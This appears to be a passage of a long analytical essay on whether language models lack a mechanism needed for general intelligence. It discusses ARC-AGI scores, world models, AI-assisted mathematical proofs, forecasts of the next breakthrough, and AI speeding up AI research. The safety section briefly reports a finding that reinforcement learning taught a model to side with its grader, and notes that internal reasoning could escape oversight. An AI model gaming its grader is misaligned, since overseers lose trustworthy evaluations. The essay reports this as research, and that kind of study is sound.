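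*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open language model. Several copies of the model wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples, and another copy reviewed the results. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

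Small systems improved as well. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger gave a program some basic concepts and let it search for the rules that best compressed each puzzle, without using a neural network. The program solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. That is far below the leading scores, but it shows how much a few good assumptions can reduce the need for data when someone knows which ones to build in.

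High scores on the first two versions of ARC may reflect extensive practice rather than an ability to learn from three examples as people do. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. During one evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3, the code used in ARC files, although nobody had mentioned ARC or its colour codes. After that much practice, a model may only need to recognise which familiar kind of rule a puzzle uses. Under Chollet's definition, a model that needs more practice to reach the same score is less intelligent.

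### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 makes such practice harder, because its private games differ deliberately from the public ones. It also tests whether a system can choose its own data, since a player learns the rules only by trying things. For each level the score is

(h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

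Reports usually give the human score as 100%, but a typical person wouldn't solve every game. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level.

No leading model scored above 1% in March 2026. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and part of its trouble was the testing software, which threw away its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains. Keeping the reasoning and summarising older material tripled Sol's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% followed in September. Faisal gives these scores for December:

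| Model | Standard software | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Special software can inflate such results. In ARC Prize's early trials, software that researchers had built around similar games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports its 99% on the public games, which anyone can study. The results in the table's last column are harder to dismiss, because the games were private and the companies offer the settings for general use.

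The most important result for sample efficiency is that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next.

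Astra was efficient only in its use of experience. A run of 55 games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. Astra had also received far more training before the games than any person could have.

That history fits Griffiths's comparison with evolution, in which a slow and wasteful process can produce a fast learner. It also counters the claim that a system that learns slowly in training must adapt slowly afterwards. It supports the resource-limit view, because the fast learning came from more training, more computation and better use of memory. A defender of the missing-mechanism view can reply that the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, as ARC Prize itself stresses. In a new job, the evidence may take months to arrive, and there may be no clear signal that a task is complete.

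## What other mechanisms are said to be missing?

Besides continual learning, critics of scale say general intelligence needs a model of how the world changes, built-in rules for combining symbols, one all-purpose reasoning algorithm, and the ability to create concepts. These claims are harder to test than the one about continual learning. It is easy to confirm that a released model's weights stay fixed, but training may already have produced a world model or a set of rules inside the network without anyone designing it.

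### Predicting states instead of words or pixels

Yann LeCun set out the case for world models in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A world model takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. In LeCun's preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, Enc(x), and the later scene y into Enc(y). A predictor P tries to work out Enc(y) from Enc(x) and the action a. Training lowers the squared distance between the prediction and the result:

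‖P(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖².

When a car drives past a tree, we can predict where the car will be in a second but not how each leaf will move. A model that predicts pixels is penalised for every leaf it gets wrong, while JEPA's encoder can ignore the leaves. But the encoder could also ignore everything and give every scene the same numbers. The model's predictions would then always be correct but useless, so designers need a way to prevent this. Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) does it by penalising encoders whose outputs don't spread out evenly.

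To act, the system tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun doubts that larger language models will acquire this ability, because they learn from text, which describes the physical world poorly, and they commit to each token without first predicting its consequences.

The best-known evidence is Meta's V-JEPA 2. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. It could then control arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Given pictures of the goal and of stages along the way, it moved a cup to the right place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. It took 16 seconds to choose each action, while a comparison system that predicted video took about four minutes.

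This is good evidence that predicting abstract states is an efficient way to learn about movement, but much weaker evidence that language models can't plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. When the model needed a line to rhyme with "grab it", internal activity associated with "rabbit" appeared before it wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Predicting pixels has also worked better than LeCun's argument suggests. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates scenes that a user can explore for several minutes.

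V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers and trained by gradient descent. LeCun's proposal therefore mainly changes what training rewards, and it adds a search over actions. If he is right, part of what language models lack comes from the incentive set by their training objective rather than from the kind of network they use.

### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that thought needs variables, and operations that work on any value those variables take. For example, someone who understands "double x" can apply it to a number they have never seen before.

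Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023), a collection of arguments that Skalse doesn't necessarily endorse, gives an example of what goes wrong without variables. A basic network is trained to repeat binary numbers but sees only odd ones, which all end in 1. A person would learn to copy the input, but the network can learn that the last digit of the answer is always 1, so it answers 0111 (seven) when given 0110 (six). Training it on more odd numbers won't correct the mistake.

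Skalse also describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thoughts must have parts we can rearrange, as sentences do, because anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Fodor's followers conclude that ordinary neural networks, which have no such built-in structure, will eventually hit a limit. Skalse finds the argument persuasive but the conclusion suspiciously strong.

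Early experiments supported the critics. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow commands such as "walk twice". The networks also learned "jump", but almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly.

Five years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni got a different result from a small, standard transformer. The task used an invented language in which "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "lug fep" three blue ones. Someone who works out that "fep" means "three times" can interpret "wif fep" without having seen it. People gave the right answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and it made some of the same kinds of mistakes. The researchers had trained it on a long series of small languages, each with new meanings, so memorising any one of them was useless and the network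 could improve only by learning how to combine words.

This refutes the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to combine words systematically. But the network failed completely when the answers were longer than those in its training, so it had not learned a fully general rule. Lake and Baroni designed the training to teach this one skill, and ordinary training might not teach it. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that larger networks with more data do learn to combine parts of tasks in new ways if the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations.

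Marcus now puts more weight on symbolic tools outside the network. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that the proof relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds or thousands of people built over several years. He is right that the whole system was a hybrid, but Claude wrote the formal proof that Lean checked, so the result also shows that a neural network can use symbols extremely well without having them built in.

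### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis makes the more sweeping claim that general intelligence is a single algorithm, which a system either has or doesn't have. In Ruthenis's account, when the algorithm is given an unfamiliar environment and a goal, it quickly finds good rules of thumb without much trial and error.

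Ruthenis thinks language models have a huge stock of ready-made procedures. If a user writes that vulpnftj = −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable. Ruthenis's explanation is that the model fills in a blank in a procedure for sums, which belongs to a more general procedure for equations, and so on. On this view, only gradient descent can add new procedures, so a larger model has more of them but still lacks the algorithm that would create new ones.

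The main argument for this is an analogy with universal computation. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system either meets this standard or doesn't, and surprisingly simple systems do. Ruthenis argues that people are universal in a similar way, because with pen and paper we can reason about anything from chess to particle physics.

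The analogy is weak because Turing-completeness is too easy to achieve. Kraus and colleagues proved that a transformer with the right kind of notes can imitate any computer program, so language models already qualify by this standard. So does Conway's Game of Life, which has no intelligence and consists of a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on.

Ruthenis must therefore mean the ability to find a good program quickly, but speed is a matter of degree. Levin search eventually finds a good program, though it may take longer than the age of the universe. A learner that needs ten attempts and one that needs ten million are equally universal. Ruthenis's other analogy, with probability theory, has the same weakness, since people vary in how often and how badly they break the laws of probability.

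Learning can still have sharp thresholds. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's account, a learner that can hold four items in memory can discover a rule that a learner with three can't. But that threshold comes from having more of an existing resource, which is the opposite of what Ruthenis's argument needs.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March to over 60% in September. Part of the jump comes from the squared scoring rule, under which an eightfold gain in efficiency can raise the score on a level from 1% to 64%. Better training might produce such a gain without any single new algorithm.

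Ruthenis also allows that a system might have the algorithm in a weak form that outsiders could hardly detect, which makes the claim difficult to refute. But Ruthenis does make one clear prediction, that a system without general intelligence would be useless for intellectual progress. Language models have since produced important mathematics, so either they have the algorithm or research can make progress without it.

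### Why early success might not continue

Skalse's collection also disputes a common argument for scale, that a large enough model should eventually answer questions as well as a person. The argument is that answering a question can be treated as predicting the next words of a good answer, and models get steadily better at prediction as they grow. Skalse replies that even GPT-1 predicted next words better than people do, though its answers were far from human level.

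A big enough lookup table, like the one Block imagined, would also predict text almost perfectly, though nobody could build it. A method therefore has to get good enough with the data and computing power people can obtain. This objection to the argument for scale is sound, and is essentially the weak form of the missing-mechanism view, but it doesn't show that transformers improve too slowly.

Skalse compares scaling to trying to reach the moon with a longer and longer ladder. Every extra metre of ladder brings the top a metre closer, but nobody would expect the project to succeed. The comparison illustrates why steady progress is not enough. However, an engineer could calculate roughly when a ladder would collapse, while nobody has a similar calculation for language models.

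The historical examples are stronger. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, can correctly label about 45% of the pictures in a standard collection, but no amount of work will get them to 99%. Programs that searched ahead and scored positions with hand-written rules beat every human at chess, but the same approach failed at Go.

A later result weakens another of Skalse's examples. GPT-3 could play chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words, which Skalse took as a sign that it had memorised chess positions rather than learned to search. Astra has since completed unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people usually need.

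### Can models create concepts?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debate whether AGI is likely to arrive soon. Benson-Tilsen argues that models get better at known kinds of task without acquiring the ability to originate ideas, which would include reinventing a known concept. In Benson-Tilsen's view, a child mostly works out for herself what a chair is and then learns that people call it a "chair", while a language model copies the concept from the way people use the word.

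Benson-Tilsen thinks that this ability depends on many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a long search, and that people have found few of them. His evidence is that models do badly at truly novel tasks, need enormous amounts of data, and fail to make connections that a person with the same knowledge would make.

Demski agreed with all these observations at the time. When Demski discussed category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, with models, they explained the textbook material well but made basic mistakes once a question departed from it. When asked to prove something new, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove. But Demski suspected training was partly to blame, because it rewarded models for doing what users asked instead of admitting they couldn't.

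Demski's main reply is that new training methods keep raising the limit on what models can learn. A model that only imitates text can't be expected to do much better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings can improve it further, as long as people can recognise better answers, and training with automatic checking can take it beyond that point. Demski expects models to approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. They might also infer new general rules. In one experiment Demski cites, a model given only the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could sometimes write the code for it.

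A member of the audience objected that Demski was dealing with one shortcoming at a time and should expect others that nobody had thought of yet. Demski answered that a failed attempt to improve a model doesn't stop researchers from trying again. This is a good answer if there are many small shortcomings, but it gives little guidance on how long a fundamental one would take to fix.

### Three results in mathematics

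Mathematics is a good test of Benson-Tilsen's claim, because a model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem. Some AI results clearly come from search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write and repeatedly improve programs that look for better solutions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36 and did worse on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, said an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

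**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so in a grid with spacing 1/√65, a point away from the edge has 16 others one unit away. That gives about 8n pairs. Finer grids can give more, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

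In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It showed that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs. People had posed the problem, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but that no human deserved credit for the solution. On that description, the model found a new use for existing ideas, which is more than trying variations on Erdős's grid construction but doesn't clearly involve a new concept.

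The Jacobian conjecture was that a map made from polynomials always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the conjecture on 19 July. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem.

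Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A mathematician can verify such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. But three polynomials in three variables, with degree up to 5, have 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps to try. Fable must have had a very good way to narrow the search. Still, it produced an example, so "powerful search" is a fair description as long as it doesn't mean blind search.

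The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function, a function that encodes the primes, has real part 1/2. This would limit how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate, because a nontrivial zero with real part β contributes an error of roughly x^β. If x is a trillion, x^0.5 is a million and x^0.6 is about 16 million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof rules out values of β other than 1/2. The hardest part of the proof establishes an upper limit of roughly √x on certain weighted sums over primes. A zero with β greater than 1/2 would break that limit. Since the zeros are symmetrical about 1/2, none can have β less than 1/2 either.

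To get the upper limit, Alpöge and Claude adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. The method uses polynomials that equal zero several times over at one point, as (x − 1)³ does at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are known operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links.

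Alpöge's contribution was also large. In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude moved far ahead. The work also followed earlier AI results. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that by October, AI had proved that the nontrivial zeros are within 3/8 of the line where β = 1/2.

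Marcus concludes that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. That may well be true, but it isn't a general limit on AI mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's brute-force chess win in 1997. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, and did so by examining huge numbers of positions. Marcus is more convincing about how far the success will spread. Lean can check every step of a proof, and nothing similar exists for business or most of biology.

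### Was there a new concept?

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Claude's use of theta lifts looks like a new connection. It's too early to know whether it is also a new kind of mathematics, because mathematicians are still working out how the proof works.

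The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the AI proof of the hypothesis proves the right statement and that several independent programs accept every step. Explaining the proof is much harder. Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, then called that figure a joke and put the length at about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

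*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, reduces the central estimate to thirteen statements but doesn't prove them. In December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation that still leaves out the arithmetic bound. These gaps are in the explanations for people, not in the Lean proof.

We can't use Demski's deductive closure to tell whether Claude created a concept, because every theorem follows from its axioms and even the most original mathematician works inside the closure of what people already know. Concepts matter because they make proofs easier to find and understand. If mathematicians can use long chains of theta lifts to solve other problems, that will be good evidence that Claude contributed a concept. The proof will look more like an extraordinary search if the chains turn out to be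 an unnecessary detour.

Either way, the results came sooner than several forecasts suggested. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, as Williams reports. In August, Claude had raised the proven share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* responded that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved", three months before the full proof.

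Benson-Tilsen's observation that models do badly at novel tasks is also out of date for mathematics. The claim that they don't originate concepts may still be right, but it can no longer be used to predict that they will fail at frontier mathematics research.

### Looking for a mechanism inside the network

Good performance doesn't prove that a network has a particular mechanism. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, whereas a driver with an accurate map would have found a way round. A test for a mechanism therefore needs cases like these detours, where a network that has the mechanism would answer differently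 from one that has only learned its usual results.

Researchers can also look for the mechanism directly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

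A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed its internal activity to represent a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This is strong evidence that predicting text-like sequences can produce a world model nobody built in, although a board with 64 squares is much simpler than the physical world.

Researchers have to test failures just as carefully. If a model succeeds once it has more steps or a better way of taking notes, it wasn't missing the mechanism. If it succeeds only after further training, researchers can look for the mechanism in the network before and after the training to check whether the model learned something new or started using what it already had. A missing mechanism is the best explanation when extra resources don't help and careful probing finds no trace of it, though a probe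 can miss a mechanism that the network represents in an unexpected way.

The same approach could test Benson-Tilsen's claim, since reinventing a known idea counts as originating it. A developer could remove every trace of one mathematical concept from a model's training text, then train the model on problems that the concept makes much easier. If researchers found internal activity corresponding to the concept, and suppressing that activity made the model fail at those problems but not at others, the model would have created the concept itself.

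## What does the answer change for forecasts and for AI safety?

Even if careful tests showed that language models lack a mechanism that general intelligence needs, AGI might still be close, because someone could find the mechanism next year. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) makes this argument against people who say that AI needs a "new paradigm" and conclude that nobody needs to worry about it yet.

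### How long might the next advance take?

Alexander first asks how large the missing advance would have to be. LeCun and Marcus mostly think the field went wrong with language models. On that view, AGI needs an advance about as important as the transformer, or at most as important as deep learning. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before the essay, and modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years before it.

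The next step uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the mathematics for the version in which the median remaining time equals the time so far. If t₀ years have passed without an advance, the probability that the whole gap will exceed t years is t₀/t. The probability that the next advance arrives within x more years is therefore

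1 − t₀/(t₀ + x) = x/(t₀ + x).

| Within | Advance as large as the transformer (t₀ = 9) | Advance as large as deep learning (t₀ = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 6% |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 9 years | 50% | 36% |
| 27 years | 75% | 63% |

Alexander's headline figure is a 25% chance of another breakthrough like the transformer within three years, which is about as soon as people who think language models are enough expect AGI. By the same rule, the last row gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years, which matters just as much. The argument is a good reason not to be sure of a long delay, but it doesn't make a short one likely.

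Alexander adds that a new method would take effect faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, which they have now done. A company that adopted a new method in 2030 could use it to train a full-size model almost immediately.

The chips and the money would be there, but the method might not run well on those chips. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer will share its limits. A design that avoided those limits by working through its steps in order would leave much of a parallel chip idle, and engineers might need years to make it fast.

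### Does the time already elapsed predict the wait?

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends Lindy's Law with an example about two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago, someone who knows nothing else about geysers should expect to wait far longer for the first. The essay applies the same rule to the scaling trend, which has lasted about seven years, and gets a 22% chance (2/9) that it will end within two more. Scott Alexander admits that he doesn't know what the assumed distribution would mean for AI.

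The geyser example assumes that the visitor doesn't know the geyser's schedule. A visitor who knew that it erupts every hour and last erupted 50 minutes ago should predict a wait of ten minutes, not 50. Ord explains that when a radioactive atom's half-life is known, the time already waited doesn't change its chance of decaying soon. If nobody knows the half-life, a long wait is evidence that the half-life is long. If every decay rate up to some maximum is equally likely beforehand, the probabilities approach the formula above.

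Caves (2008) concludes in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. Under the rule, their chance of winning by 2005 was 9/(79 + 9), or 10%. Assuming a one-in-30 chance each year, about that of an average team, it was 1 − (29/30)⁹, or 26%. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second method was better because it used what people knew about baseball.

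We can also estimate a time scale for AI research from the dates Alexander lists for earlier advances. If advances arrive at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−3r). Three large advances have followed the first neural networks in about 70 years (multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning and the transformer), which gives a 12% chance. If we count only from 2010, there has been one advance in 16 years, the transformer, which gives 17%. If chain of thought and training on human feedback also count, there have been three in those 16 years, which gives 43%.

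Alexander's 25% is within that range, so it is a reasonable guess, although it depends heavily on what counts as a large advance. It also covers any large advance, which might not be the one AGI needs. If there were an even chance that it was, the probability of getting the needed advance would be about 12%. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks many ideas are still missing, would presumably give a lower figure.

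Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's Law, that laboratories have little reason to risk money on new paradigms while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would resume. "A few months" looks optimistic. If the next design, like the transformer, shows its full advantage only at scale, a laboratory might need an expensive training run for each candidate to tell which was best.

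### Anthropic's faster progress

AI itself may shorten the search. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

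The factor of two is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

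Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the work, and tripling it takes nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

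### Is AI speeding up discovery or only refinement?

We can't answer this from METR's estimate, because benchmark scores rise in the same way whether a company cleans up its training text or invents a new kind of memory. There is good reason to suspect that refinement gains more, because models are strongest where a program can check the result, and on *TASTE* most of them did little better than chance at picking the research proposals that experts preferred.

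The need to run experiments is another obstacle. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling refutes the strictest version of this view, that extra research work achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. Davidson still expects that a shortage of computing power could slow research later, particularly if many good methods show their advantage only at large scale. Producing new designs faster would then help little, because finding the good ones would take many large training runs.

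However, while working on the Riemann hypothesis, where Lean could check each step, Claude found a connection that mathematicians had missed. Some proposed mechanisms are nearly as easy to test. Researchers can find out within hours whether a small network keeps an old skill while learning a new one, so AI could try many remedies for catastrophic forgetting. Testing whether a system develops good judgement over a year in a job takes much longer. AI is therefore likely to speed up the search most for mechanisms whose benefits appear quickly and in small models.

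If the search for mechanisms has also doubled in speed, three years of searching now takes 18 months, and Alexander's 25% applies to that shorter period. If only refinement is faster, the period is still three years. It might even be longer, because quick returns from refinement give laboratories less reason to search for mechanisms.

The same uncertainty affects more dramatic forecasts. Cotra calculates that if each speed-up leads to a larger one, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research, but expects it to be two to three times faster either way. If a mechanism is missing and AI can only refine the present design, models would reach that design's limits sooner and progress would then slow down.

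### What can today's models teach about later ones?

If models fall short mainly through limited resources, safety research on today's models is evidence about stronger ones. Researchers can measure a fault at several model sizes, as they do with loss, and estimate whether it will get better or worse in larger models. If today's models lack a necessary mechanism, the most dangerous systems may work differently from anything researchers can study now. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, finds it plausible that an AI could pass a forecasting site's test for human-level performance and still be a paradigm away from any system that could directly threaten human survival. Years of safe behaviour by language models would then be weak evidence that the later system was safe.

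Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warn that AI could cause human extinction, draw a similar lesson from evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain slowly, but people then learned and invented far faster than evolution could adjust them, and now want many things that don't help them reproduce. An AI's abilities might likewise grow until its training no longer keeps it safe.

One reply is that human abilities took off because language let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned, most of which had previously died with the learner. AI developers already build on what they learn from one model to the next, so there may be no similar leap to come. This reply is good for training but much weaker for models in use, because most of what a copy learns on a job still disappears. Continual learning, the mechanism with the strongest case for being the missing one, could therefore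 bring the kind of accumulation that has already happened according to this reply.

How much of today's safety evidence applies to future systems depends on which new mechanism they use. At present a developer can test one set of weights and give every customer the same one. If 10,000 copies each learned from a different workplace, they would soon become 10,000 different models, and the test results would describe only the model they started from. A design that reasoned in internal numbers instead of text would leave no chain of thought for safety staff to read. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught a model to side with its grader, and this result doesn't obviously depend on the transformer, so developers should expect the same danger in any system that learns from scores.

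### How sudden could the change be?

Steady growth in resources should usually bring steady gains, which gives people time to notice a problem in a weak model before a strong one has it. A new mechanism could bring years of gains at once. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers was worth about 350 times more computing power at 2023 budgets. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if someone found an equally large improvement on the transformer today and used it to train a model at full scale, the gain would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress, since 10^2.5 is about 320. The jump would be sharper if Ruthenis were right that general intelligence is all or nothing.

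The contrast isn't perfect, because removing a shortage can also produce a jump, as it did when software let Astra keep its earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. New mechanisms can also start badly. For example, early experiments on moving a model's experience into its weights have produced modest gains on simple tasks.

Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as follow trends, with set triggers for governments to revise their plans. Their examples of triggers include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both would work well if resources were the main limit. If the main limit were a missing mechanism, a better trigger would be a model that learns a new skill on the job and still has it weeks later, without notes.

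### Would limits on computing power work?

If resources are the main limit, governments can slow AI by controlling chips and data centres, though by less than one might expect. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better methods, which gives about 11 a year. If a treaty froze total hardware, only the factor of 3 would remain, so a gain that now takes one year would take a little over two. A freeze would probably also slow the improvement in methods, because researchers need computing power for experiments.

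Limits on the largest data centres also lose their effect on any given AI ability as its computing cost falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold fall each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

Byrnes thinks a new method might avoid such limits altogether. In that essay, Byrnes asks how much hardware it would take to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people had learned to build one. Byrnes estimates that the brain has about 10^14 connections, each carrying at most about one signal a second, and allows one arithmetic operation per signal, which makes 10^14 operations a second. The graphics card in an expensive gaming PC of 2023 can do 8.3 × 10^13, and Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one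 such PC would be enough. The median forecast on the site Metaculus, for a less demanding standard, was 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 3,600 of those cards.

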